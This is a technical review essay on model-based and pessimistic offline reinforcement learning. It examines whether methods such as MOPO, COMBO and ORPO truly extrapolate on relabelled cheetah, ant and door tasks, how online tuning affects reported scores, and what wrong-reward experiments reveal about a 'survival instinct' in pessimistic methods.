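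The result is weaker on the ant task. In Yu and colleagues' 2020 table, BRAC-v scores slightly higher than the best logged episode, although they wrote that offline methods without a model could not outperform it. CQL later beat that episode by 7 per cent, compared with 9 per cent for MOPO and 20 per cent for COMBO, while MBPO scores close to zero. The narrow margins are unsurprising, since the new task is so similar to the old one.

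The ant's scores may also count rewards differently from the log they are compared with. *Augmented World Models Facilitate Zero-Shot Dynamics Generalization From a Single Offline Environment* (2021) describes an attempt to rebuild the task, whose log was not in the original code release. To match MOPO's score, the researchers had to leave out the "living reward", a bonus for staying alive, when relabelling the log, and then add it back when training and evaluating the policy. If the bonus is 1 per step, it can add 1,000 points to a full episode. The published batch max may not include the bonus, in which case the policies' lead over the log could come entirely from it. Another team's reconstruction does not prove how the original scores arose, but it is a good reason to put more weight on the cheetah results.

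On the door task, COMBO succeeds in almost every run and CQL in little more than a third. MOReL also uses a learned model but does only slightly better than CQL, so having a model does not by itself explain COMBO's lead.

The type of log probably can't explain the cheetah result without the change of reward. Logs that record a policy's training contain diverse data, which do seem to favour MOPO. With the original rewards, it also beat BEAR and BRAC-v on all three D4RL logs of this kind. But its lead over CQL on the half-cheetah was small. Yu and colleagues report that MOPO scored 53.1 and CQL 46.2 on the training log, and their averages across all four ordinary half-cheetah logs work out at 48.5 and 47.1. Under the jumping reward, MOPO's return is more than five times CQL's.

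A learned dynamics model also doesn't always lead to a policy better than the best logged episode. In the simulated HIV treatment, with the original reward, MOPO's average return was 13,484.6, higher than BEAR's 11,709.1 but lower than that of the best logged episode (the batch max).

### What happens without the penalty

Yu and colleagues tested how much MOPO's penalty matters by removing it. On D4RL's halfcheetah-mixed, a training log with its original running reward, the average return barely changed, from 6,405.8 to 6,409.1. It fell from 4,016.6 to −980.8 on the jumping task and from 2,530.9 to 18.6 on the ant task.

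The jumping figure has a standard deviation of 5,625 over six seeds, so individual runs must have differed by thousands of points. Removing the penalty therefore made the method unreliable on this task rather than uniformly bad. MBPO, which Yu and colleagues describe as essentially MOPO without the penalty, averaged 2,971.4 on the same task. The difference between the two could come from the choice of rollout actions or from chance, since MBPO had only three seeds. But on the ant task, both versions without the penalty failed.

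Yu and colleagues suggest that the penalty matters more on the relabelled tasks because these require more generalisation and so demand more of the model. This fits how the errors arise, since a policy that learns to run from logged running data stays mostly where the model has plenty of data. Jumping takes the policy away from those data, and because the policy is rewarded for height, it can gain reward where the model overestimates height.

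The ensemble also matters, because without a penalty or an ensemble, MBPO's scores fell to −68.7 on the jumping task and −720.1 on the ant task. Replacing the predicted standard deviation with a measure of disagreement between the networks had a smaller effect, giving scores of 3,577.3 and 2,256.0 respectively.

### Does the uncertainty estimate predict the model's errors?

MOPO bases its penalty on an estimate of the model's error, but in *COMBO* this estimate predicted the true error poorly on the jumping and ant tasks. Yu and colleagues tested this by scaling both quantities to lie between 0 and 1 and fitting a straight line. If MOPO depends on its penalty, one would expect the estimate to be more accurate. They suggest that its inaccuracy may be the main reason why MOPO does worse than COMBO.

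An experiment in *MOPO* suggests that poor error estimates did not lower the method's score on the jumping task. Yu and colleagues replaced the estimate with the true prediction error, which they could compute because they had the simulator. The average return was 3,818.6 with the true error and 4,016.6 with the estimate. The standard deviations are 136 and 144, so the drop may be partly chance, but there is no sign of an improvement. On the ordinary halfcheetah-mixed log, using the true error raised the return from 6,405.8 to 6,984.0. The researchers could not run this test for the ant because they were unable to obtain the true model error from the simulator.

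The two findings are compatible. A penalty mainly has to keep the policy away from places where the model fails badly, and a crude error estimate may do that even if it can't reliably tell small errors from medium ones. Also, the right quantity to penalise, according to the theory, is G, the effect of an error on future return, which is not quite the same as the size of the error. Under the jumping reward, for example, an error in the height of the body probably matters more than an equally large error in the angle of a foot.

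Dropping the uncertainty estimate is not enough to explain why COMBO scores higher than MOPO, since the two methods differ in other ways. Half of each COMBO training batch comes from the log, compared with 5 per cent for MOPO, and COMBO's rollouts on the jumping task follow the learned policy instead of random actions. Yu and colleagues also tested a plain combination of CQL and MBPO, which uses no uncertainty estimate. It averaged 4,053.4 on the jumping task, about the same as MOPO, but only 809.2 on the ant task and 62.7 per cent on the door. In the same comparison, COMBO scored 5,392.7, 2,764.8 and 100 per cent. The choice of states at which to lower the values also seems to matter.

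Later work suggests that model errors are easier to detect than the COMBO experiment implies. *Reward-Consistent Dynamics Models Are Strongly Generalizable for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2023) trains a second network to distinguish logged transitions from model-generated ones. During a rollout, the ensemble generates many possible next states, and the method favours those that look most like real transitions. It stops the rollout when even the selected state looks implausible. Luo and colleagues found a strong correlation between this network's scores and the model's prediction errors, and the reduction in errors allowed them to extend rollouts to 100 steps. One version of their method still subtracts MOPO's uncertainty penalty. The benchmarks are D4RL and NeoRL, a second collection of offline logs, so the results do not show whether the network would detect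 the model's errors about jumping when the logged data come from running.

### Optimistic rollouts with a pessimistic policy

A penalty can also make a method simulate less of the unfamiliar behaviour it needs to learn about. Zhai and colleagues illustrate this with an agent that moves in a square, where the logged data cover only a diagonal band through the middle. The highest rewards are in the upper right corner. A policy trained with MOPO does not reach it, because the uncertainty, and so the penalty, grows with distance from the band.

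Their method, ORPO, trains two policies. One explores inside the model with an uncertainty bonus, so its reward is r + λu. ORPO then relabels these simulated transitions with the penalised reward r − λu, using a separately chosen λ, and adds them to the log and to ordinary pessimistic rollouts. The final policy learns from the combined data, which includes more unfamiliar behaviour, but the reward for that behaviour must still outweigh the penalty.

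On the jumping task, ORPO averaged 5,218.0 over five seeds, compared with 4,411.8 for the researchers' own run of MOPO. On the harder version, with random data and a penalty for dangerous postures, ORPO scored 4,867.9 and MOPO scored −1,881.8. ORPO's jumping score is close to the one published for COMBO, but the two teams may not have used identical logs and rewards.

These experiments also include an unusually direct comparison of learning with and without a model. ORPO trains its final policy with TD3+BC, a method that normally uses no model and combines value learning with a term for imitating the logged actions. Alone, TD3+BC averaged −4,733.3 on the jumping task, far below the average logged episode. With ORPO's simulated data added, it reached 5,218.0. The settings may have differed, but a difference of almost 10,000 points is hard to attribute to settings alone.

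Too much optimism can make ORPO fail. On a training log of the walking robot, it scored about 92 on the D4RL scale with a small bonus for uncertainty, 8.6 with a bonus a hundred times as large and 0.1 with one a thousand times as large. Zhai and colleagues also found that the penalty on the final policy was necessary. They warn that ORPO may do worse than ordinary pessimistic methods where unfamiliar actions are strictly prohibited.

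### Newer methods without explicit pessimism

*Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* drops the penalty altogether. Its method, NEUBAY, keeps a probability distribution over possible dynamics models instead of relying on one. It trains an agent that remembers what has happened so far, so the agent can adjust its behaviour as it learns which model fits.

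NEUBAY simulates several hundred steps at a time, whereas MOPO used 5 or 25. Without pessimism, long rollouts were essential in the NEUBAY experiments for keeping value estimates from growing too high. A likely reason is that the method has to estimate the value of the state where a rollout stops, and this estimate counts for less when the rollout is longer. With a discount factor of 0.99, it keeps 95 per cent of its weight after 5 steps but only about 5 per cent after 300. Longer rollouts also give the model's errors more time to accumulate, so NEUBAY needs additional measures to contain them.

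NEUBAY is competitive with leading pessimistic methods on D4RL and NeoRL, and it set new records on seven datasets. In a simpler test with single decisions, its approach did particularly well on low-quality data, where pessimism failed. The relabelled cheetah would be a natural next test, because data recorded from running is low-quality data for a jumping task. But scores on halfcheetah-jump or ant-angle from 2025 or 2026 are hard to find, and it is still unclear whether a method like NEUBAY could match COMBO there without a penalty.

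## Does a high score prove extrapolation?

In *MOPO*, Yu and colleagues say that a policy can solve the jumping and ant tasks well only by leaving the support of the data. As evidence, they report that MOPO's policies score higher than the best logged episode, and they show pictures in which the robots appear to reach states missing from the log. They do not measure how far those states are from the logged ones.

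A policy can also beat the best logged episode without extrapolating. The old behaviour may already earn most of the new reward, or the policy may join logged steps in a better order. A high score is less impressive if the log already contains complete solutions, or if the researchers tuned the method's settings by running policies in the test environment. Each explanation fits at least one published task.

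### When the old behaviour still earns the reward

An ant that runs straight ahead keeps a fraction cos θ of the speed reward, so it keeps less as the angle θ grows. Yu and colleagues tested MOPO at four angles.

| Angle | Speed reward kept by running straight | Batch mean | Batch max | MOPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30° | 87% | 866.7 | 2,311.9 | 2,530.9 |
| 45° | 71% | 1,105.5 | 3,168.7 | 2,571.3 |
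| 60° | 50% | 846.7 | 1,953.7 | 840.5 |
| 90° | 0% | −901.6 | 838.8 | −503.2 |

MOPO beats the best logged episode only at 30 degrees, by 219 points. At that angle, the ant loses little reward by running straight. Over 1,000 steps, an ant could gain 219 points by running a quarter of a metre per second faster in the old direction, with no increase in the control penalty. This is plausible because SAC deliberately varies its actions during training. A policy that ran the same way with less randomness might beat every logged episode without turning.

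Ordinary benchmarks have a related weakness. According to *Offline Preference-Based Apprenticeship Learning* (2021), training on zero or average rewards is very competitive with training on the true rewards for many D4RL tasks.

The jumping task is less open to this objection, since the typical logged episode scores badly there.

### Where MOPO stops working

Yu and colleagues conclude that MOPO generalises to 45 degrees but not to 60 or 90. They describe its score at 45 degrees as almost equal to the batch max, although the score is only 81 per cent of that maximum. They think MOPO cannot generalise when the new task requires states completely outside the support of the logged data. They associate this case with logs whose average and best returns are both fairly bad.

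But at the two steepest angles, 60 and 90 degrees, the best logged episode beat MOPO's average by about 1,100 and 1,300 points respectively. A single episode may have been lucky, so copying it might not give the same return every time. Still, a lack of good examples can't fully explain MOPO's failure at these angles.

A low score can also have causes other than missing data. *The Impact of Data Distribution on Q-learning with Function Approximation* (2021) measures the statistical distance between the data and the behaviour of an optimal policy. Rewards fell as this distance grew, even when the data covered every state-action pair. The suggested reason is that information about values spreads poorly when the data are far from optimal behaviour. Steeper angles could make the ant task harder in this way even if every useful step were in the log.

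The batch max at 45 degrees already looked too high for the four rows to share one log, and a calculation supports this. For one episode, let X and Y be the summed speeds along the two axes and C the total control cost. The return at angle θ is then

R_θ = X cos θ + Y sin θ − C

Eliminating X and Y gives

R₄₅ = 0.816 R₃₀ + 0.299 R₉₀ + 0.115 C

In Gym, the ant has eight joint actions between −1 and 1, and the control cost is half the sum of their squares, so it is at most 4 per step, or 4,000 over an episode of 1,000 steps. Given that limit, if no episode's return exceeds 2,311.9 at 30 degrees or 838.8 at 90 degrees, none can exceed about 2,600 at 45 degrees, but the published maximum at 45 degrees is 3,168.7.

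The averages don't fit either. The same method gives

R₆₀ = 0.577 (R₃₀ + R₉₀) + 0.155 C

This equation also holds for average returns, so the averages at 30 and 90 degrees imply an average of at most about 600 at 60 degrees, but the published average is 846.7. A constant bonus for staying alive would lower both limits and widen the discrepancies.

The decline in MOPO's scores may therefore not be due to the angle alone. The scores also varied widely between runs. At 60 degrees, the reported spread of 1,103.7 is larger than the average score.

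### Beating the best episode without an unseen step

Stitching can raise a policy's return far above the batch max. Suppose a log contains only two episodes, each with two steps:

| Logged episode | Reward for the first step | Reward for the second step | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| s₀ → x → a | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| y → x → b | 0 | 5 | 5 |

The highest return in the batch is 5. From s₀, an agent can take the first step of the top episode and then the second step of the bottom one, following the path s₀ → x → b for a return of 10. Without discounting, Q-learning finds this path by giving the step from x to b a value of 5 and the step from s₀ to x a value of 5 + 5 = 10. The policy's return is twice the highest in the batch, although both of its steps are in the data.

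Longer episodes leave room for larger gains from stitching. If a task has ten stretches and each logged episode earns 5 on one of them and nothing on the rest, stitching could raise the return from 5 to 50. So no fixed multiple of the highest return in the batch can prove extrapolation.

The example also weakens another argument in *MOPO*. Yu and colleagues note that an agent trained online does much better than the logged episodes, and infer that an offline agent must leave the support to improve. In the example, an agent trained online from s₀ would also reach 10, twice the best logged return, but an offline agent could match it using logged steps.

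In the ant results at 30 degrees, CQL and BRAC-v both passed the batch max, contrary to the claim in *MOPO* that model-free methods cannot. But BRAC-v's lead of 21 points is well within the variation between its three runs.

CQL's lead is hard to treat as proof that a method has learned about new states. *Conservative Q-Learning for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains that value updates in such methods never use estimates at states outside the data. CQL's policy could still reach new states during the test and happen to act well there, since a neural network produces an action for any state. But stitching or steadier running would explain the lead more simply, and could also explain MOPO's score, which is only 57.5 points higher than CQL's.

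On the jumping task, the methods without a model could in principle stitch too, but none beat the best logged episode. This suggests that MOPO and COMBO do more than stitch. However, a learned model can predict short movements that connect one logged trajectory to another nearby, so its advantage might come partly from better stitching. Stitching requires much less generalisation than predicting a jump unlike anything in the log.

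The height of the cheetah's body could help decide between these explanations. COMBO's average return of 5,308.7 over 1,000 steps is about 5.31 per step. If the reward caps speed at 3, as it probably does, at least 2.31 of this must come from height. At 15 points per metre, the body must be at least 15 centimetres above its initial height on average. The same calculation for MOPO gives about 7 centimetres.

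*COMBO* and *MOPO* do not report how often the running cheetah reached such heights, or at what speed, but anyone with the log could count this. The case for extrapolation would be much stronger if the cheetah rarely or never reached them, while stitching would be a serious possibility if it often did, perhaps while bouncing or rearing up early in training.

The best return achievable by stitching would be a better baseline than the batch max. Researchers could estimate it by grouping nearly identical states and searching for the path with the highest return that uses only logged steps. The estimate would depend on how similar states must be to be grouped together, so researchers would need to try several thresholds.

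### When the log already contains the solution

The batch max for this task is a success rate of 100 per cent, so at least one logged episode ends with the door closed, although Yu and colleagues say that an offline agent has to generalise beyond the logged behaviour to close it. The batch mean of 5 per cent suggests that there are many more such episodes. If the episodes last 50 steps, as in the image-based version of the task, the 50,000 transitions make up 1,000 episodes, of which about 50 succeed.

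An agent could discard the other 950 episodes and imitate the successful ones. *COMBO* does not include this baseline, so it is unclear how much of COMBO's 98.3 per cent success rate requires anything more. The task still tests a useful ability, and CQL succeeded only 36.7 per cent of the time. But that ability is finding rare successes in a log where most episodes earn nothing, which is not extrapolation.

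One way to test this would be to delete the successful episodes and train again. If COMBO still closed the door, it could not be copying complete solutions, although it could be stitching together parts of failed attempts. A stricter test would be to delete every transition in which the door moves towards its closed position. COMBO would then have to predict the effect of pushing the door shut from data on other movements.

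### Choosing settings in the test environment

Researchers must choose some settings of an offline method before training, such as the strength of a penalty or the length of a rollout. For most of the ordinary benchmark logs, Yu and colleagues tried 1 and 5 for each of these two settings in MOPO and reported the best final performance. On the relabelled tasks, they chose different values for the cheetah and the ant, and used random rollout actions because these gave higher scores.

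Trials in the test environment can supply information that the log lacks. In the corridor where every logged run goes right, the log contains no evidence of what the action labelled "left" does. Suppose one setting produces a policy that goes left and another produces one that goes right. Running both in the corridor shows that going left is better. The chosen policy then reaches +3 by leaving the support, but the researchers learned that this was the right choice from the trial, not the log.

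COMBO chooses most of its settings without such trials. For each candidate, the researchers calculate

E_ρ[Q] − E_D[Q]

which is the average estimated value of simulated state-action pairs minus the average for logged pairs. They pick the setting with the lowest result, since a low result suggests that the method does not overestimate unfamiliar behaviour. In *COMBO*, they compare a pessimism strength β of 0.5 with one of 5 on nine D4RL logs, and the rule picks the better setting every time. On one Hopper log, for example, β = 5 gave a difference of −2,035.9 and a score of 97.2, while β = 0.5 gave −740.7 and 75.0.

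All nine comparisons use the original rewards. On a relabelled task, where the best behaviour may be unfamiliar, a rule that selects for low values on unfamiliar behaviour could lead to too much pessimism. COMBO also depends partly on online tuning, because its rollout lengths for the cheetah and the ant come from MOPO. Even so, COMBO scored higher than MOPO on the jumping task with much less help from the test environment, so online tuning alone is unlikely to explain why model-based methods do well there.

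### How much difference can tuning make?

Kurenkov and Kolesnikov (2021), in *Showing Your Offline Reinforcement Learning Work*, argue that researchers should report how performance changes with the number of policies they try online. They illustrate this with published results for Hopper, where the behaviour cloning figures imply three trained policies with returns of about 1,390, 1,813 and 2,179. The average return is 1,794 from picking one policy at random and 2,057 from trying two and keeping the better. Trying all three and keeping the best gives 2,179.

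CQL averages 1,773 if the researchers try one policy, slightly less than behaviour cloning. With 30 tries it reaches 2,832. Behaviour cloning looks better when researchers can try only a few policies, and CQL looks better when they can try many. MOPO improves only from 11 to 78 over 30 tries. Tuning can find the best policy a method has produced, but it can't help much if they are all bad.

Tuning some methods more than others can also change their ranking. In one of Kurenkov and Kolesnikov's comparisons, MOPO overtook two other methods only when its settings were chosen from about twice as many options.

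In *A Clean Slate for Offline RL*, Jackson, Berdica and colleagues (2025) object that many supposedly offline results involve an unstated number of online trials. They define a method as an algorithm together with a fixed range for each hyperparameter, so choosing a different range for each task counts as proposing a different method for each task.

In their own procedure, they train 20 policies with randomly chosen settings and record each one's returns over many episodes. They then simulate tuning by repeatedly drawing eight of these policies and choosing which one to try next. Each trial reveals the return of a single episode, as it would in practice. The final score is the true average return of the policy that looks best after a given number of trials. More trials can temporarily lead to a worse choice, because some policies have high returns in individual episodes but a lower average.

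When Jackson and colleagues tested ten methods this way, MOPO, MOReL and COMBO never ranked above sixth on non-locomotion tasks and did not beat behaviour cloning on them. This is probably due in part to settings that suit locomotion, since researchers had developed these methods largely on locomotion tasks. But the settings are not the only problem, because replacing the algorithm that trains the policy improved the results on most datasets.

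Jackson and colleagues also point out that earlier methods with a learned model, including MOPO and COMBO, used the test environment's own rule for when an episode ends. That rule is another source of information beyond the log. It could help on the ant task by identifying which unfamiliar postures count as a fall. It would make no difference on the cheetah task, where episodes end only at the time limit.

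More recent work also finds that the number of trials matters. In *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025), raising the validation budget from 50,000 to 100,000 environment steps improved the results in 10 of 12 environments. On one maze in *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a randomly chosen offline policy scored −8.5 and the best scored 44.5. *Adaptive Policy Selection and Fine-Tuning under Interaction Budgets for Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats online trials as a limited resource needed both to choose a policy and to train it further.

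*Escaping Path Mirages in Offline Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses Jackson and colleagues' procedure to evaluate a new method on a maze task. The method's success rate reaches 80 per cent after 35 trial episodes and 84 per cent after 200. Similar figures for the jumping cheetah would show how much of a method's lead remains when researchers can try only a few policies.

Another option is to avoid online trials altogether. In *Fully Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Fellows, Wibault and colleagues (2025) choose settings using a learned distribution over possible dynamics models. They estimate how far these models are from the true dynamics, and compare ways of training a policy by the median return the models predict. On standard benchmarks, their tuning procedure did about as well as online tuning or better.

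That approach would be attractive for relabelled tasks, but it still has to estimate how good the models are from the log. If the log contains only running, a model could predict all the logged movements accurately and still be wrong about jumping. A simpler safeguard would be to tune on one relabelled task and test on another. For example, researchers could choose the settings for the ant at 30 degrees and then run a single policy at each of the other angles.

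### Measuring distance from the data

Researchers could also measure directly whether a policy leaves the data, most simply by comparing its actions with those in the log. *Mildly Conservative Regularized Evaluation for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) does this for three methods by running each trained policy, collecting 51,200 actions and plotting them beside the same number of logged actions. The plots use t-SNE, which reduces many dimensions to two and is designed to keep similar points together.

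On a half-cheetah log of random behaviour, almost all of BCQ's actions fell outside the logged ones, even though Fujimoto and colleagues designed BCQ to choose actions resembling those in the log. Most of TD3+BC's actions also fell outside. On a log of a policy's training, all three methods stayed close to the data. A method's design is therefore not a reliable guide to whether its policy stays within the data.

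Distances in a t-SNE plot can be misleading, so these plots give little idea of how far outside the data an action lies. They also leave out the states. An action may be common in the log when the cheetah is upright but new when it is tipping over. Levine and colleagues warn that the states a learned policy visits may differ greatly from those in its training data, so a useful measure has to include both states and actions.

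One measure of extrapolation would be the distance from each state-action pair the policy visits to the nearest pair in the log. For the cheetah, a pair consists of 23 numbers, 17 for the state and 6 for the action. Researchers could run the policy in the simulator, scale each number by its usual variation in the log, and compute this distance at every step. To decide what counts as far away, they could set aside some logged episodes and measure their distance from the rest of the log.

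Suppose 99 per cent of the pairs in these held-out episodes lie within a distance of 0.8. If 40 per cent of the policy's pairs lie further away than that, the policy spends much of its time outside the data. If only 1 per cent do, its pairs are no more unusual than those in the log. But each pair contains 23 numbers, so an extreme height could be hard to notice among 22 ordinary values. It would be sensible to check height and speed separately too.

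The theory in *COMBO* offers another possible measure, although Yu and colleagues do not report its value for any trained policy. When half the training data come from the log, the average penalty on the policy's state-action pairs is

ν = E_ρ[2(ρ − d) / (ρ + d)]

where ρ and d are a pair's frequencies under the policy and in the log. The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 2 if they do not overlap at all. These frequencies are hard to estimate directly, but a classifier can help. If it is trained on equal numbers of pairs from the policy and the log, and gives a probability p that a pair came from the policy, then (ρ − d)/(ρ + d) is approximately 2p − 1.

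However, a high ν does not prove that the policy has left the support. In the version of the corridor where one logged run in a hundred goes left, a policy that always goes left uses only logged steps, but each of those steps is a hundred times as common under the policy as in the log. This makes ν 2 × 0.99/1.01, or about 1.96. By this measure, the policy is almost completely different from the data, although the distance from each of its steps to the nearest logged example would be zero.

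Researchers could also calculate ε(π), the total estimated model error in the theorem from *MOPO*, without running the policy in the simulator. A large value suggests that the policy goes where the model is unreliable. But ε(π) is only as accurate as the error estimates it adds up, and these were poor on both the jumping and ant tasks.

Distance from the data also does not show whether the policy acts well in unfamiliar states, since a robot that falls over may reach them too. To test this, researchers could reset the simulator to the unfamiliar states that a policy visits and compare its return from there with that of a behaviour-cloned policy. A large, consistent lead would be much better evidence of extrapolation than a return above the batch max.

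## How much of the performance needs the reward at all?

Researchers can test more directly whether a method has learned from the rewards by replacing them. In a wrong-reward control, they train an agent on useless or misleading rewards and then score it with the true one. If it does as well as an agent trained on the true reward, the method didn't need the true reward to reach that score.

Li, Misra and colleagues ran this control with about 16,000 agents in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2023). They found that offline methods often learn good policies from wrong rewards, and that these policies are sometimes better than those learned from the true reward.

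### Zero, random and negated rewards

The researchers tried three kinds of wrong reward: zero for every transition, a random number between 0 and 1 for each transition, and the negated true reward. The negated reward is the harshest test, because an agent that fully maximised it would do the task as badly as possible.

The experiments covered CQL and four other methods. ATAC and PSPI train a policy against the least favourable value function that the data allow. IQL learns values without estimating them for actions that aren't in the data, and Decision Transformer learns to predict the next action from recent history and a desired return.

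Fifteen of the logs came from D4RL, five for each of three simulated robots: the hopper, the two-legged walker2d and the half-cheetah. Each robot has one log of random actions, one from a half-trained "medium" policy, one from an expert, and one that mixes medium and expert data. The fifth, medium-replay, holds everything recorded while the medium policy was training. The table gives ATAC's scores on nine of these logs, averaged over ten seeds with 50 test episodes each.

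| Log | Behaviour cloning | ATAC, true reward | Zero | Random | Negated |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| hopper-medium | 53.3 | 84.8 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| hopper-medium-replay | 26.7 | 101.5 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| hopper-medium-expert | 53.6 | 104.2 | 106.4 | 92.2 | 90.4 |
| walker2d-medium | 68.1 | 86.8 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| walker2d-medium-replay | 19.3 | 85.7 | 67.2 | 66.5 | 42.3 |
| walker2d-medium-expert | 103.0 | 105.9 | 96.8 | 93.6 | 72.7 |
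| halfcheetah-medium | 42.2 | 51.2 | 43.1 | 43.0 | 41.4 |
| halfcheetah-medium-replay | 35.9 | 47.4 | 33.7 | 31.1 | 40.3 |
| halfcheetah-medium-expert | 67.9 | 91.5 | 46.4 | 44.9 | 41.0 |

(Behaviour cloning scored 111.9 on the mixed hopper log in *MOPO* but only 53.6 here. Li and colleagues used version 2 of the D4RL logs, which may explain the difference.)

In hopper-medium, the true reward includes a bonus of 1 for every step the hopper stays upright, so under the negated reward it should fall over as soon as possible. But ATAC's hoppers stayed up for an average of 997.6 of 1,000 steps, compared with 457.2 in the log, and scored 91.5.

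On the expert logs, ATAC and PSPI scored at least 88 with every wrong reward on all three robots. IQL and CQL were less reliable. On the hopper's expert log, IQL fell from 110.3 with the true reward to 48.5 with the negated one, and CQL fell from 101.2 to 0.7 with zero rewards.

### Where the reward mattered

On half-cheetah, by contrast, ATAC with wrong rewards did about as well as behaviour cloning on the medium log and much worse on the mixed one. On the half-cheetah log of random actions, CQL scored 30.7 with the true reward, 1.0 with zero rewards and −5.4 with negated ones.

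When trained on the mixed log with negated rewards, ATAC, PSPI, IQL and CQL all scored between 37.9 and 42.4. The medium policy's own log averages 40.7, so these agents had probably learned to run like the slower of the two policies, as one would expect if they followed the negated reward but stayed within the data. Decision Transformer scored 78.3, almost the same as with the true reward. Li and colleagues suggest that it is insensitive to the labels because it does not explicitly maximise returns.

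Performance also depended on the reward with the medium-replay logs for the hopper and the walker. These logs contain the behaviour of many policies, so an agent can stay within the data and still do badly. On the hopper's log, PSPI scored 101.4 with the true reward and 31.0 with the negated one, although its hoppers stayed upright for all 1,000 steps in both cases. The bonus for staying upright adds up to 1,000 over such an episode, which is about 31 on the D4RL scale, where 100 is a return of about 3,234. The hoppers trained on negated rewards were therefore probably standing almost still.

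### What else changed besides the reward

For the hopper and the walker, Li and colleagues also deleted the transitions in which the robot falls before training on wrong rewards. A terminal flag in effect adds a state to the data in which the agent can stay for ever, so falling over would have counted as a way to stay within the data. But this means that the wrong-reward runs differ from the ordinary ones in two ways. To separate the effects, the researchers also trained agents on the true reward with the falls deleted. These are the scores for walker2d-medium:

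| Method | True reward | True reward, no falls | Zero, no falls | Random, no falls | Negated, no falls |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ATAC | 86.8 | 86.4 | 76.6 | 76.8 | 72.7 |
| PSPI | 87.7 | 85.2 | 71.2 | 72.2 | 77.5 |
| IQL | 78.4 | 39.3 | 62.8 | 72.0 | 53.3 |
| CQL | 81.4 | 2.1 | 2.0 | 1.2 | 14.5 |

CQL also collapsed with the true reward once the falls were gone, so the wrong rewards don't explain its collapse. The researchers suspect its training became unstable without terminal signals.

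Deleting the falls can also raise scores. On the hopper's random log, ATAC scored 5.6 with the true reward, 22.6 with zero rewards and 30.5 with negated ones. Much of this improvement came from deleting the falls, since ATAC scored 18.8 with the true reward when they were deleted. The half-cheetah results are easier to interpret because its episodes never end early.

The researchers also used the true reward to choose settings. For every method except Decision Transformer, they tried up to four settings on each log with each kind of reward and kept the one with the best true score. They then trained ten new agents with that setting. With negated rewards, they selected ATAC's most pessimistic setting on 11 of the 15 D4RL logs, compared with 4 when the rewards were correct. Someone without the true reward would not have known to make that choice, so the published scores may be somewhat better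 than such a person could expect.

### How pessimism can replace the reward

Li and colleagues explain their results with a small grid world. An agent has 20 steps to reach a key without touching lava. It receives +1 for reaching the key, −1 for touching lava and −0.01 for any other move. The log contains 100 identical episodes that take the best route to the key and 400 identical ones that touch the lava. Recording stops when the agent touches the lava, but an agent that reaches the key can stay there until time runs out.

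Behaviour cloning copies the more common route, touches the lava and gets a return of −1.19. PEVI, a pessimistic method for small problems like this one, gets the best possible return of 0.92 whether its training rewards are correct, zero, random or negated.

PEVI can do this because it gives the lowest possible value to any state for which the log contains no further action. The lava episodes end in such a state, while the successful ones continue to the time limit. Suppose all rewards are zero and the lowest value is −1. Working backwards, PEVI gives the lava route a value of −1 and the key route a value of 0, so the agent goes to the key. Negated rewards add a bonus for touching the lava, but the agent still avoids the lava if the lowest value outweighs the bonus.

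Something similar probably keeps the hopper upright. ATAC's value estimates can fall to twice the discounted return from receiving the worst logged reward for ever. If that reward is −3 and the discount factor is 0.99, receiving it for ever is worth −300, but the estimated value of an unfamiliar state can fall to −600. Staying upright can then have a higher estimated value than falling, even if every upright step has a negative reward.

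This tendency to stay within the data over the long term is what the researchers call a survival instinct. They prove that a sufficiently pessimistic method approximately solves the following constrained problem, even though nobody has programmed the constraint into it:

maximise V_r̃(π) subject to V_c(π) ≤ 0

Here r̃ is the reward in the log, whether or not it is correct, and V_r̃(π) is the policy's expected discounted return under it. The cost c(s, a) is 1 if (s, a) lies outside the support and 0 otherwise, so V_c(π) is the expected discounted number of steps outside the support. Since costs are never negative, the constraint requires the policy to stay within the support at every step.

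The proof works because the log does not determine the rewards of missing state-action pairs. A pessimistic method has to do well under every reward function that matches the logged rewards, including r̃ − λc, which subtracts a large penalty λ outside the support. A policy can do well under that reward only if it rarely leaves the support.

The proofs cover ATAC, PSPI and several methods that learn a dynamics model. They cover MOPO only if its penalty outside the data's support is much larger than its hand-picked penalty is guaranteed to be. The experiments did not include any method with a learned model, so it is unclear how strong the effect is for MOPO or COMBO in practice.

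### When staying in the data is good enough

Staying within the data helps only if the data lead to good behaviour. Li and colleagues call this property of the data positive data bias and define it for a set of possible training rewards. For each reward, they measure how far the true return of the policies that solve the constrained problem falls below the optimum. If the gap is never more than ε, the data are 1/ε-positively biased, apart from a small allowance for approximate solutions. If the largest gap is 0.1, for example, the degree of bias is at least 10.

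Their main theorem combines this with the survival instinct. If the method is pessimistic enough and has enough data, the policy it learns is unlikely to leave the support, and its true return will be at most slightly more than ε below the optimum. They call offline reinforcement learning "doubly robust" because it can succeed with either a correct reward or favourable data.

Data from an optimal policy have an infinite positive bias, because a policy can stay within the data only by behaving optimally. But data that are good for imitation do not always have this bias. If an expert occasionally takes a very bad action, behaviour cloning will rarely copy it, but a wrong reward could make a pessimistic method choose it every time, since the action is in the data.

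Length bias is a more common source. It occurs when longer episodes tend to be better, for example because recording stops after a serious mistake. In hopper-medium, an episode's score is almost proportional to its length. The half-cheetah logs have no length bias because every episode lasts 1,000 steps, which explains why training with wrong rewards worked so much worse there.

### How episode endings can reveal the task

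The researchers also tested 15 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World, such as opening a door or inserting a peg. For each task, they recorded 10 episodes from a scripted policy and 100 with random noise added to its actions. They tested the trained agents on goals that were not in the logs.

On the peg task, ATAC succeeded in 82 per cent of tests with the true reward, 88 per cent with zero rewards, 83 per cent with random ones and 92 per cent with negated ones. Behaviour cloning succeeded in 58 per cent. But on the drawer-opening task, ATAC's success rate fell from 72 per cent with the true reward to 35 per cent with zero rewards, while behaviour cloning reached 88 per cent. CQL's success rate at opening a door fell from 82 per cent to zero when the rewards were negated.

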